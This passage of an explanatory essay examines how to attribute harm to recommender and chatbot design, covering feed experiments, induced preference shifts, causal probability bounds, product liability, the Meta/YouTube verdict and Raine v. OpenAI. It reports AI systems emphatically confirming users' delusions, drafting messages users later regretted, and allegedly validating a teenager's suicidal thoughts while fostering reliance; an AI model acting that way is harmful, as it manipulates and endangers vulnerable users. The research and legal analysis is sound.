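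People chosen in a separate random draw could earn $2.50 for each hour by which they cut their use over three weeks. They used the apps for 56 fewer minutes a day during that period. After the payments ended, they still used them for 19 fewer minutes a day in the first three weeks and 12 fewer in the next three, which suggests that use is partly habit.

Allcott and colleagues fitted an economic model to these results and estimate that self-control problems account for 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. The 22-minute effect is better established, because the larger figure depends on assumptions such as how quickly habits fade. Even the smaller effect might not carry over to an ordinary phone, since surveys guided participants in choosing limits that matched their own ideal use. The control group also underestimated its future use, but only by about 4%, which seems too small an error to make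 a worthwhile service harmful for a typical user.

*Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a later policy brief, reports large differences between people. Self-control problems added less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. About 42% didn't want to change how much they used their phones. The brief puts the loss from overuse at $4.62 per person over three weeks, or roughly $20 billion a year for all American social media users. It also cites estimates that a single platform's benefits to its American users are worth between $50 billion and over $300 billion a year. People can therefore use a platform more than they would like and still be much better off with it.

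The experiment did not vary how the apps ranked their content, so it can't show how many of the 48 minutes would disappear if a company optimised for something else. Some apps would probably be tempting with any ranking.

### Using a platform and wishing it did not exist

A person with perfect self-control might also use a platform they would rather see gone. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2024) tested this in 2023 with more than 1,000 American college students who used TikTok or Instagram. In each of three situations, the students put a price on deactivating their accounts for four weeks. Their answers could affect how much they were paid and whether they had to deactivate.

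| Situation | TikTok users, on average | Instagram users, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Only the student deactivates | Want $55 | Want $47 |
| The student deactivates after the other participants at their university have been asked to | Want $39 | Want $37 |
| All participants at the university deactivate together, including the student | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

In the last situation, 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users were willing to pay for everyone to leave. The most common reason they gave for still using the platform was fear of missing out. Each person who joins leaves non-users slightly worse off, so people can have good reason to join a platform even if they would prefer that nobody used it.

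A general dislike of technology companies, or of seeing other people on their phones, probably doesn't explain the main result. To check this, Bursztyn and colleagues repeated the experiment with map apps. Users valued these less when everyone would lose them, but the value remained large and positive.

There are two other reasons for caution. The joint deactivation would happen only if two-thirds of a university's students signed up, and Instagram users put the chance of this at about 45%. Only 57% of those who began the TikTok survey and 46% of those who began the Instagram one agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and people who wanted to be rid of an app may have been more willing to agree.

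The results show that "no service" can mean two different baselines. The average TikTok user in the study was $55 better off with the app than without it if everyone else stayed, but $24 worse off than if they and the other participants all left. A student's decision to keep the app is good evidence about the first comparison but not about the second. This kind of trap can arise even when the system optimises the right objective. If TikTok ranked videos exactly as its users would on reflection, missing out on them might be even more unpleasant.

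### Whether a free choice breaks the causal chain

In the earlier example, a person watches the feed until two in the morning and sleeps through a job interview. The feed may well pass the but-for test, but so may the friend who recommended the app and the company that made the phone. One way to narrow the list is to trace the causes back from the harm and stop at the last free and informed decision. The viewer knew about the interview, could see the time and could have closed the app. On this view, the company running the feed offered an opportunity, and missing the interview was the viewer's own doing.

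People usually don't blame a supplier for the results of a customer's own choice. We don't blame a bookshop, for example, when a customer stays up to finish a thriller. The European Commission applies a similar idea in its draft guidance, which excludes incidents caused by users' unexpected errors, and a company can make a related argument in court by blaming misuse.

Unlike the bookshop, a video platform tracks how each customer behaves and changes what it offers next. Engineers train the ranking model on records of when people stopped watching, and the company keeps the version that makes them stop later. Because the company optimised for the decision to watch another video, it can't describe that decision as an outside event that came between its ranking and the missed interview.

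Suppose that in a large randomised trial, 30% of users with a chronological feed watch past midnight, compared with 40% of users with a ranked one. Everyone who stayed up chose to, but the ranking caused the 10-percentage-point difference by changing what people chose.

This is a good answer to the claim that choice removes causation, but it doesn't establish that the company did anything wrong. Novelists, chefs and teachers also try to hold people's attention, and their success can be just as predictable. The extra 10% of users may have found something worth staying up for. To count the influence against the company, a critic needs to know whether the ranking gave people more of what they value on reflection or made it harder for them to stop. The defence is also weaker for children, who, as Allcott and colleagues note, may form habits more easily and be less aware of their own self-control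 problems.

### When the feed changes what people want

The discussion so far has assumed that users have stable preferences, which the feed either serves or exploits, but a feed can also change those preferences. A system that aims for long-term engagement has an incentive to do so, because some tastes are easier to satisfy than others. There may be more videos that suit them, or people who have them may watch more predictably. The usual metrics don't measure this change, so a feed that replaced all of someone's interests and then satisfied the new ones would have excellent engagement figures.

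Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose comparing the preference changes a feed causes with "safe shifts", their term for changes that the feed's designers trust. Treating any departure from a user's initial preferences as suspect is one option, but a crude one, since people's tastes change anyway. The ideal comparison would be with how a user's tastes would develop if they could see everything available and choose freely. Nobody has data on such a user, so the researchers use the changes that would occur with a feed that picks items at random.

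Let *x*<sub>*t*</sub> be the item the user chooses at time *t*, *u*<sub>*t*</sub> their preferences at that time, and *u*<sub>*t*</sub><sup>safe</sup> the preferences they would have had under the trusted alternative. If *r*(*x*, *u*) is the value of an item according to preferences *u*, the size of the shift is:

*D* = Σ<sub>*t*</sub> E[*r*(*x*<sub>*t*</sub>, *u*<sub>*t*</sub>) − *r*(*x*<sub>*t*</sub>, *u*<sub>*t*</sub><sup>safe</sup>)]

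*D* is how much more valuable the chosen items are under the preferences the user developed than under those they would otherwise have had. Carroll and colleagues tested the idea on simulated users. Each column below shows the value of the same choices under a different set of preferences.

| What the feed optimises | Preferences the feed produced | Initial preferences | Preferences with a random feed |
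|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| All three columns together, over the long term | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The feed that optimises long-term engagement scores highest when judged by the preferences it produced and lowest when judged by the other two sets. With the random feed as the trusted alternative, its *D* is 7.49 − (−1.09) = 8.58, compared with 3.70 for immediate engagement and 0.71 for the feed in the last row. The last-row feed was bound to do well in the last two columns, because the researchers trained it on them. The more informative result is that it achieved about 30% less engagement than the long-term feed.

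A real company can't look up its users' preferences, so the researchers also trained a model to infer them from past choices and predict how a new feed would change them. The predicted scores were sometimes far from the true ones, but they ranked the long-term feeds with and without the penalty correctly.

The simulation shows that optimising engagement can shift preferences, but not how often this happens in practice, because the researchers deliberately built a setting in which shifting preferences would increase engagement. During the trial on X, people gradually changed whom they followed, which suggests that something similar can happen to real users, although following new accounts isn't the same as acquiring new values.

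Even with better data, this comparison could penalise a feed for a change the user welcomes. Someone might be delighted that a feed has turned them into a keen birdwatcher, but the result might score badly by the preferences they would have had with a random feed. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their method will penalise some harmless feeds, and they treat a large shift in preferences as a reason to investigate.

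### How users rated disempowering conversations

Chatbots can affect people's beliefs and decisions more directly than a feed can. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated classifier to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead someone to form false beliefs about reality, make value judgements that aren't authentically their own, or act in ways that don't fit their values. They call this disempowerment potential because a transcript seldom shows what the user really values or does next.

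Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential to distort someone's view of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Typically, the chatbot emphatically confirmed a user's belief that they were being persecuted or had a divine identity. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in under 1% of conversations about software, but in about 8% of those about relationships and lifestyle. In some of these, users asked what to write to a partner and sent the chatbot's words unchanged.

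Users themselves asked for moral verdicts and ready-made messages, usually accepted them, and seldom pushed back. In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

The ratings differed when there were signs that the potential had become real. Conversations in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs still scored above average, but those in which users had acted against their own values, or adopted judgements that weren't theirs, scored well below average, often because users expressed regret. Some sent a message the chatbot had written and then said "it wasn't me". People can regret a message once they see its effects, but someone who has come to believe in a conspiracy has no reason to give the conversation a thumbs-down. High ratings are therefore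 least informative when a conversation has changed the beliefs the user relies on to judge it.

This doesn't show that users prefer disempowering answers. Sharma and colleagues point out that each rating covers a whole conversation and that they have no data on how the same users would have rated a different response. People who want reassurance may give higher ratings whatever the chatbot tells them. The researchers also tested a preference model (also called a reward model) on 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering answers. Best-of-*n* sampling with up to 32 responses per prompt didn't make such answers much more or less common. Training on a well-designed proxy may therefore be less risky than training on raw thumbs ratings, although this one didn't solve the problem.

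### The case for taking choices at face value

One objection to all of this evidence is that critics are replacing people's judgement with their own. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the reflective side's preferences are the person's real ones. But someone who plans on Sunday to spend the week learning Italian doesn't know how tired they will be on Wednesday, and they do know when they choose the sofa instead. Plans often reflect what people think they ought to enjoy, and a critic who finds guitar practice more worthwhile than videos may only be expressing a taste. A company that ranked videos by what it thought people should want would have more power over them, and its mistakes would be harder to notice. Sharma and colleagues share part of this worry, warning that even a well-meaning AI risks disempowering people if it substitutes its values for theirs.

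What people say they want isn't reliable either. Survey answers depend on how and when the question is asked, and people like to give respectable ones. Decisions made in advance can also be wrong. Allcott and colleagues warn that a time limit nobody can relax may lock people into choices they later regret.

Regret, too, is weak evidence of harm. The morning after a late night, people feel tired and have forgotten some of the fun, so they may regret an evening that was still better than any they would otherwise have had. In the example where the feed became harder to stop watching, users watched three more videos per session than they wanted but were still better off by 2 than with no feed. A lack of regret doesn't prove that there was no harm either, as the conspiracy conversations show.

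This case is strong against bans and uniform limits, which would burden the many people who are content with their use. It is weaker against the judgement that a particular ranking serves people badly. Someone has to choose a ranking, and any ranking will influence what people watch, so keeping the current one isn't a neutral way to respect their choices. People also make a choice when they set a time limit or offer money for a whole campus to leave TikTok, and respecting their choices doesn't settle which should count when they conflict. But if someone uses a feed heavily, is satisfied with it and turns down a free and convenient limit, a critic needs strong evidence to claim that the feed harms them.

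### Telling informed preference from exploited impulse

The most useful evidence comes from choices people make away from the temptation. Allcott and colleagues call a feature addictive if users choosing in advance would rather not have it, even though they use it in the moment. A feature is engaging if it makes users want to set aside more time. Both kinds of feature increase minutes watched, but a company could tell them apart by asking users to set next week's limits with and without the feature.

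A short delay can also help distinguish an impulse from a preference. In the experiment with time limits, some people could override a limit at once, while others had to wait two, five or 20 minutes. If someone no longer wants to continue after two minutes, the wish was probably an impulse, but if they wait and then watch for another hour, it looks more like a preference.

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several signs that a company could look for in its own data:

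- Users often leave as soon as the feed suggests a break.
- Their ratings of a session rise with its length at first and then fall.
- Sessions get longer while fewer people open the app.
- Autoplay increases the viewing of some kinds of video, such as celebrity gossip, much more than others.

None of these is conclusive. A break might remind people of an appointment, and users might leave because a rival has improved. They also suggest using regretted time to diagnose problems, rather than to set a target, because a feed that nobody opened would cause no regret.

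To link an exploited impulse to the objective, a company would also have to vary the ranking. It could randomly assign users to a feed optimised for minutes or one optimised for ratings, then offer everyone the same limits. If people with the minutes feed set stricter limits or paid more for them, that would be good evidence that the objective, and not just the general appeal of videos, was working against what they wanted.

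Such a test could still miss people whose preferences the feed had already changed, because they might no longer want a limit. To find them, the company would need a comparison group whose tastes had developed with a different feed from the time they joined. It could then explain to both groups how each feed works and let them try both before choosing. If each group preferred the feed it was used to, the experiment would show that the feeds shape preferences, but not which group's preferences to use in judging harm.

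## Attributing one person's harm to a design choice

A large trial can show that ranking a feed by minutes spent causes more people to sleep badly than ranking it by ratings. But even perfect data about groups can seldom show whether one person who became ill after a year on the minutes feed would have become ill anyway. Courts therefore need rules for deciding cases in which nobody can know the answer.

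### From an excess of 50 to one user's chance

Suppose a company runs a year-long randomised trial, so large that we can ignore sampling error. In the trial, 450 of every 1,000 users with the minutes feed develop a sleep disorder, compared with 400 of every 1,000 with the ratings feed. The minutes feed therefore adds a net 50 disorders per 1,000 users. This is the number of users it harmed minus the number it helped, and we can't learn either number from the trial. Some people might well sleep better with the minutes feed, for instance because they find its shallow videos easier to stop watching than the absorbing ones that viewers rate highly.

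The table shows two ways of dividing up the same 1,000 users.

| With the minutes feed | With the ratings feed | If the minutes feed helps nobody | If it helps as many as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disorder | No disorder | 50 | 450 |
| Disorder | Disorder | 400 | 0 |
| No disorder | Disorder | 0 | 400 |
| No disorder | No disorder | 550 | 150 |

Both columns fit the trial results exactly, as does every case between them. Maya had the minutes feed and developed the disorder. If the feed helps nobody, 400 of the 450 people in her position would have been ill with either feed, so the chance that it harmed her is 1 − 400/450, or about 11%. In the last column, the feed harmed all 450, so the chance is 100%.

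Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, derive the general version. They call Maya's chance the probability of necessity. Let *p*<sub>m</sub> be the rate of bad outcomes with the minutes feed and *p*<sub>r</sub> the rate with the ratings feed. Then:

max(0, *p*<sub>m</sub> − *p*<sub>r</sub>) / *p*<sub>m</sub> ≤ probability of necessity ≤ min(*p*<sub>m</sub>, 1 − *p*<sub>r</sub>) / *p*<sub>m</sub>

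The lower bound holds because the feed must have harmed at least enough people to account for the excess illness. The upper bound holds because it can't have harmed more people than became ill with it (450), or more than would have stayed well without it (600). With rates of 0.45 and 0.40, the bounds are 0.05/0.45 = 11% and 0.45/0.45 = 100%. Tian and Pearl prove that nobody can tighten these bounds without further data or assumptions.

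The 11% figure is exact only if the exposure never prevents the outcome in anyone, which epidemiologists call the "no prevention" assumption. That assumption may be safe for asbestos and lung disease but is much less safe for two video feeds. Both figures also assume that Maya resembles the people in the trial.

Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, asks what fraction of a whole population a change leaves worse off. For a switch from the ratings feed to the minutes feed, Kallus's bounds put this fraction between 5% and 45% of all users, or 50 to 450 people in every 1,000. Dividing these counts by the 450 who became ill gives Maya's range again. Kallus adds that even a change with no average effect can leave many users worse off.

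### Ways to narrow the range

The range doesn't come from sampling error, so adding participants would not narrow it, but knowing more about the participants can. Suppose half of the 1,000 users watched after midnight before the trial began.

| Users | Ill with the minutes feed | Ill with the ratings feed | Number harmed | Chance for someone who became ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 who watched after midnight | 300 | 200 | 100 to 300 | 33% to 100% |
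| 500 others | 150 | 200 | 0 to 150 | 0% to 100% |

The totals are still 450 and 400, but the feed must now have harmed at least 100 people instead of 50. It must also have helped at least 50 others, so the assumption behind the 11% figure was false. If Maya was a late-night viewer, her lower bound triples. A lawyer for the company would presumably prefer the figure for all users, and both figures correctly describe the same trial.

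Kallus applied this method to an experiment with unemployed people in France, asking how many would lose out if the state replaced private job counselling with public counselling. On average, the change would slightly increase the number of people back in work within six months, so a government might well make it. The data were compatible with nobody losing out until the analysis took account of people's characteristics, which raised the lower bound on the number who would lose out above zero. The change must therefore leave some people unemployed who would otherwise have found work, though Kallus acknowledges that the method can't identify them.

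A further option is to combine a trial with records of what people chose for themselves. Tian and Pearl invent a lawsuit over a drug whose manufacturer has good evidence that it is nearly harmless. In a trial, 16 of every 1,000 patients die with the drug and 14 without it, which gives a lower bound of only 12.5%. Outside the trial, 1,000 patients choose the drug and 2 of them die, while 1,000 refuse it and 28 die. The argument then goes as follows:

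1. According to the trial, 14 in 1,000 patients would die if nobody took the drug. That is 28 of these 2,000.
2. The patients who refused the drug account for all 28 of those deaths.
3. None of the patients who chose the drug would therefore have died without it.
4. The drug must have caused both deaths among them, so the probability is 100%.

Tian and Pearl admit that they contrived the numbers, and the argument fails if the trial and the records describe different kinds of patient. But the example shows that the case for attributing one person's harm to a cause can be strong even when the average effect is small. A platform that runs trials and also lets people choose between feeds could have both kinds of data. Evidence about how a cause works can also narrow the range, and *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) extends this approach to cases where researchers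 know only part of the mechanism.

Dawid, Musio and Murtas (2017), in *The Probability of Causation*, explain why scientists seldom have to face this difficulty. Ann has a headache and wonders whether to take an aspirin. In a trial, 30% of people recovered with aspirin and 12% without, which is all she needs to know to decide. If she takes it and recovers, asking whether the aspirin cured her means asking how two known events are related, and the trial results show only that the probability that it did is between 60% and 100%. Even that question is incomplete until somebody specifies the "counterfactual foil", meaning what Ann would have done instead, since she might have taken three aspirins or gone to bed with a wet towel around her head. Maya's 11% likewise applies only if the ratings feed is the alternative. If the company had been choosing between the minutes feed and no feed, both the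 rate and the range could be different.

### The doubling-of-risk rule

In most civil cases, a claimant must show that her account is more likely true than not. Courts have often turned this into a test of relative risk, the rate of the outcome among exposed people divided by the rate among unexposed people. The lower bound on the probability of necessity is 1 − 1/(relative risk), so it exceeds 50% when the relative risk exceeds 2. A federal court in California reasoned this way in *Cook v. United States* (1982), a case about swine flu vaccination and Guillain–Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder. Schachtman Law's *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks to Infer Specific Causation* quotes the ruling and many similar ones.

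The relative risk for the minutes feed is 450/400, or 1.125. To pass the test, more than 800 of every 1,000 users would have to be ill. If ten million people used the feed for a year, it would add 500,000 sleep disorders, but none of the 4.5 million people with a disorder could win on this evidence. If 801 of every 1,000 users were ill, all of them would pass the test, although up to half might have been ill anyway.

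The rule is right that the feed probably harmed Maya if she resembles the people in a well-run trial and the relative risk is above 2. But a relative risk below 2 doesn't prove that the feed probably didn't harm her, because the formula gives only a lower bound. *Epidemiological evidence in law*, a comment on a South Korean Supreme Court case about smoking, makes this point to lawyers. When the relative risk is below 2, the statistics alone can't show which side is more likely to be right, so the court has to look at the other evidence.

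The epidemiologist Sander Greenland has been the best-known critic of the rule. In *Relation of probability of causation to relative risk and doubling dose* (1999), he says that expert witnesses commonly equate the attributable fraction with the probability of causation that courts ask for, without qualification, though the two quantities are different. The attributable fraction is the share of cases in excess of the normal rate, which is 50/450 for the feed. According to Greenland, equating the two was by then so common that the error had entered judicial precedents and legislation.

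Part of the problem is timing, because an exposure can bring forward an illness that a person would have had later. Suppose that 400 users would develop a sleep disorder by the end of the year with either feed, but the minutes feed brings it on six months earlier in all of them and also gives it to 50 people who would have escaped it. The year-end counts are 450 with the minutes feed and 400 without it, so the usual formula gives 11%, even though the feed made all 450 people worse off. The formula correctly gives the share who would otherwise not have been ill in December, but that may be the wrong thing to measure. The European Commission's draft test for AI incidents, which is whether the harm would have occurred "in its concrete form", would arguably count the lost six months.

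Mengersen, Moynihan and Tweedie (2007), in *Causality and Association*, summarise this and other criticisms. The dose at which an exposure becomes the probable cause can be well below the dose that doubles the number of cases, so a legal threshold based on doubling may be too strict. A relative risk is also usually an average over people whose risks differ widely, as with the late-night viewers. They prefer to place each claimant in the narrowest group for which good data exist. They also warn against applying the rule to public policy, because leaving a society exposed to something with a relative risk of 1.5 to 1.9 would seem unreasonable.

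Defendants can reply, as Schachtman Law does, that Greenland's objections could be true in a given case, but the claimant has the burden of showing that they are. If an exposure harms one group much more than others, researchers can study that group, and the relative risk from that study is the right one to use. This argument is reasonable for a drug that many independent teams have studied, but less fair to the users of a feed, because the company decides whether anyone runs the trial and who sees the results.

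### How product liability names the alternative

Lawyers distinguish general causation (whether something can cause a kind of harm) from specific causation (whether it caused this person's harm). Green, Freedman and Gordis (2011) point out in *Reference Guide on Epidemiology*, written for American judges, that epidemiology addresses the general question. The probability of necessity concerns the specific one, and calculating it requires first choosing an alternative to compare against. Product liability law has a developed method for choosing one.

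The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, an influential 1998 summary of the law, distinguishes manufacturing defects from design defects. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, even if the maker took all possible care. For example, a bottle might have a hairline crack, and other bottles from the same factory show what it should have been like. A product has a design defect if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided its foreseeable risks, and leaving out that alternative makes the product not reasonably safe. If a company designs a car with its fuel tank where a rear collision will rupture it, every car is defective even though each one matches the design.

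Definitions that require an AI incident to be a deviation treat every failure like the cracked bottle. A failure caused by the wrong objective is much more like the fuel tank. The system meets its specification, so the claimant has to compare that specification with an alternative.

A reasonable alternative design is close to the earlier baseline of the best feasible alternative. It is stricter for companies than the "no product" baseline, since a car maker can't defend the fuel tank by showing that its customers are better off than pedestrians. It is more lenient than a perfect optimum, because the claimant must show that the company could have built the alternative at an acceptable cost. The standard also covers only the risk of injury. If the ratings feed would only have given people more enjoyable evenings, leaving it unbuilt is not a defect, so the standard avoids the dispute over whether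 falling short of a better outcome is a harm.

Not all American courts require proof of a safer alternative design. California has used two tests since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978). A design is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if its risks outweigh its benefits. Under the second test, the claimant has to show that the design caused the injury, and the company then has to justify the design. Jurors consider, among other things, whether a safer design was feasible.

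Expert witnesses can move a car's fuel tank on a drawing and crash-test the result. An alternative ranking model is harder to test because changing what it optimises also changes millions of individual recommendations, and through them what users do next. A claimant could easily describe a ratings feed, and even show that rival companies have built one, but would still need something like the trial above to show that it would have left fewer people ill.

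### The verdict against Meta and YouTube

In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury became the first to decide a case of this kind against social media companies. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known in court as K.G.M., testified that she began using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 9 (The Washington Times, 2026). She said that using social media as a child had addicted her and worsened her mental health struggles. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial (Fortune, 2026), leaving Meta and Google's YouTube as defendants.

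Her lawyers based the case on the design of the apps rather than on the videos and posts she saw. Section 230, a federal law, generally protects platforms from liability for what their users publish. Daily Journal's *Landmark verdict targets social media design, awards $6 million* (2026) describes the trial as a shift away from claims about content. Lawsuits of this kind typically object to features that work as their engineers intended, such as endless scrolling, autoplay and notifications, and her lawyers did not argue that anything had malfunctioned.

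In Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form — Meta* (2026), jurors had to decide whether Meta was negligent "in the design or operation of Instagram", and whether its negligence was "a substantial factor in causing harm to K.G.M." They answered yes to both questions, and gave the same answers for YouTube.

These questions don't require jurors to name a better design. Negligence implies a comparison with what a reasonably careful company would have done, but each juror could have had a different design in mind, such as no autoplay, a time limit for children or another ranking. The phrase "design or operation" covers all of these. The jurors therefore found that the companies built or ran their apps carelessly, but their verdict doesn't show that the companies optimised the wrong objective.

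The causation question is also looser than calculating the probability of necessity. California's standard jury instruction describes a substantial factor as one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm. It must be more than remote or trivial, but needn't be the only cause. In ordinary cases this still includes a but-for test. But when two causes would each have been enough, as with competing apps that would each have kept a child awake, a jury can hold both companies responsible.

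K.G.M. claimed that the apps had made her struggles worse, not that she would have had none without them. This makes causation easier to accept, since it takes less to aggravate a condition than to create one, but it makes the damages harder to calculate, because the jury has to separate the suffering the apps added from what she would have had anyway. The jury awarded $3 million to compensate her for depression and anxiety and another $3 million to punish the companies, according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). Meta has to pay 70% of both amounts and YouTube 30%.

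Those percentages are shares of responsibility, not probabilities that each app caused the harm. A court dividing a bill has to make the shares add up to 100%, but Dawid and colleagues point out that probabilities of causation can add up to more. For example, if a smoker who lives beside a busy road has lung cancer that needed both the smoke and the traffic fumes, there is a 100% probability that each caused it.

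User choice entered the case mainly through foreseeability. The jurors were asked whether each company knew, or should have known, that its service would probably endanger children who used it in ways the company could have predicted, and they again answered yes. This treats a child's compulsive use as a risk the company should have planned for, rather than an independent decision that relieves it of responsibility. The two companies' shares of responsibility also leave none for the plaintiff. An adult who had turned down a convenient time limit might have fared worse.

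The jurors also found that the companies had failed to warn adequately of the danger and that this contributed to the harm, according to Newsday. A claim about warnings uses another counterfactual, in which the app stays the same but the user or her parents know more about it. Whether a warning would have made any difference to a six-year-old depends almost entirely on what her parents would have done.

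The jury deliberated for more than 40 hours over nine days. It split 10 to 2, according to MLex, which cited the plaintiff's lawyers. That is one more vote than the nine of twelve California requires in a civil trial. Meta and YouTube asked the judge for a new trial or for judgment in their favour despite the verdict. She refused on 9 June 2026, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026), and the companies had appealed by mid-July, according to Talk 650 KSTE's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026). Google maintains that YouTube is a responsibly built streaming platform, not a social media site.

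Huamani and Ortutay (2026) report in *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in a landmark social media addiction trial* that the verdict could influence thousands of similar lawsuits. But it doesn't bind the juries in those cases. Jurors don't give reasons, so nobody outside the jury room knows whether this jury relied on research about young people in general, on the plaintiff's own history or on the companies' internal documents. Unlike a statistical study, a trial has evidence about the individual. If Maya slept well for years, began waking at three to check the feed and recovered within weeks of deleting it, a court could reasonably put her chance far above 11%.

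### The pleadings in Raine v. OpenAI

Chatbots raise the same questions, but with a different kind of evidence. In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide that April. They allege that ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, validated his suicidal thoughts over months of conversations and gave him information that helped him act on them. They claim strict product liability and negligence for both defective design and failure to warn.

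Much of the complaint describes a failure of the objective. It alleges that OpenAI designed the chatbot to deepen users' engagement and emotional reliance, with features such as memory, human-like empathy and constant agreement. The parents also proposed alternatives, asking the court to require safeguards such as automatically ending conversations about self-harm and putting parental controls on children's accounts.

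In October 2025, the parents amended the complaint to add a comparison over time, alleging that OpenAI's guidelines had once instructed the model to refuse to discuss self-harm and that later versions instructed it to stay in the conversation. If that is right, the company had already used the alternative design and can hardly argue that it was infeasible. It could still argue that the change was an improvement. A chatbot that cuts off a suicidal person may leave them with nobody to talk to, and the newer approach might help more people than it harms. As with the two feeds, a benefit to other users wouldn't show that the newer approach was safe for this user.

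In its answer, filed in November 2025, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused the death. It said that Adam had shown signs of serious risk for years before he used the chatbot, and that ChatGPT had repeatedly urged him to seek help. It also raised a misuse defence, arguing that his own improper and unforeseeable use caused or contributed to the harm. Its terms prohibited anyone under 18 from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent, and prohibited all users from bypassing its safeguards.

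The misuse defence is strongest where a user does something that no designer would expect. A company that writes rules for how its model should respond to suicidal users expects to have some, so discussing suicide with the model can't in itself be misuse. OpenAI has a better argument if it can show that Adam deliberately evaded the safeguards. Even then, a court may ask how easily a distressed teenager could evade them, and whether the company knew.

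A long history of suicidal thoughts makes it more likely that someone would have died even if they had never used the chatbot, but it may also make that person more susceptible to a chatbot that agrees with them. Group statistics can't separate these effects, and nobody could ethically run the trial that would measure them. The transcripts can partly substitute for a trial because they show what the system said at each point and how the user responded. No comparable record exists for most people who use a video feed.

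### Europe's new presumptions

Directive (EU) 2024/2853 will soon move part of this burden from injured people to companies in the European Union. It replaces the product liability rules of 1985 and covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the old rules, but the recitals say that a substantial modification, including through a software update or continuous learning, counts as placing a product on the market again.

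The Directive treats software as a product, whether it runs on a phone or in the cloud, but doesn't treat information as one. A ranking system can therefore be defective, but a video it recommends can't. Claimants can recover for death, physical injury, medically recognised damage to psychological health, and damage to property and data. They can't recover for time they wish they had spent differently, or for discrimination by itself, so a job applicant rejected because of discrimination would have to rely on other laws.

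Under the Directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, its foreseeable use and the needs of the group it is meant for. The Directive differs from the American test in that a product isn't defective merely because a better one is already on the market or arrives later. Maya could cite a rival's ratings feed as evidence of what users are entitled to expect, but the feed's existence alone wouldn't prove a defect.

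Companies hold most of the evidence, and the disclosure rules address this. If a claimant presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence it has. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets. The company may also have to compile existing data into a new document. For a feed, the evidence could include internal trials that compared one ranking with another, and surveys of how well users slept. The rules don't require a company to run a new trial or to reconstruct ratings it never collected.

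Claimants must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but courts have to presume parts of this in certain situations:

| What the court presumes | When it presumes it |
|---|---|
| The product was defective | The company failed to disclose evidence as ordered, the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that risk, or an obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the damage |
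| The defect caused the damage | The product was defective and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect |
| Either of these, or both | Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, particularly because of technical or scientific complexity, and the claimant shows that the defect, the causal link or both are likely |

The presumption about obvious malfunctions suits a cracked bottle better than a feed that optimises the wrong objective, as do the deviation-based incident definitions. The presumption about typical damage is also of limited help to Maya, because sleep disorders have many other causes. The last row fits her case best, because the recitals' example of excessive difficulty is a claimant who would have to explain the inner workings of an AI system.

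A company can rebut any of these presumptions, and can pay less if the injured person was also at fault. Under an ordinary standard of proof, Maya loses because the trial's range of 11% to 100% doesn't show that the feed probably made her ill. If a court presumes causation, the company has to prove that the feed probably didn't make her ill, and the same range can't show that either. To get the presumption, Maya must first persuade the court that a causal link is "likely", and the Directive doesn't attach a percentage to that word.

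## How incident databases classify objective failures

An incident database archives allegations, so its editors can accept more doubt about the cause than a court can when it decides whether a system harmed a particular person. The editors still have to decide whether a report belongs in the archive, and annotators then label the harm and its cause.

In the earlier example, a parent sued the video feed's company over their daughter's lost sleep and illness, while many other users lost evenings to the feed but never complained. The parent's case is much more likely to enter an incident database than theirs.

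### From a harm to a database entry

Mengesha and colleagues describe the route into a public database as a funnel with six filters. The table applies each filter to both cases.

| Filter | What has to happen | The daughter's illness | Other users' lost evenings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | The harm occurs and someone can detect it | A doctor diagnoses it | Users may not notice that their year could have gone better |
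| Attribution | Someone recognises the harm as an AI failure | The parent blames the ranking | Users blame themselves, or nobody |
| Recording | Someone makes a record, and it survives | The court keeps the complaint | The company logs minutes watched |
| Disclosure and reporting | The record reaches someone who reports it | A journalist reads the complaint | The logs stay inside the company |
| Capture | The database picks up the report | A contributor submits the news article | There is no article to submit |
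| Scope | The report fits the database's definition | It describes a specific event and a victim | A study of the pattern would normally count as an issue |

The missing comparison matters most at the first two filters, because without it nobody can detect the lost evenings or attribute them to the ranking. The parent hasn't made the comparison properly either, but has alleged what it would show, which is enough to pass the later filters.

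Even ordinary service faults are difficult to detect. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of production incidents. Engineers have even less to monitor when the harm is the evenings that users lose to the video feed.

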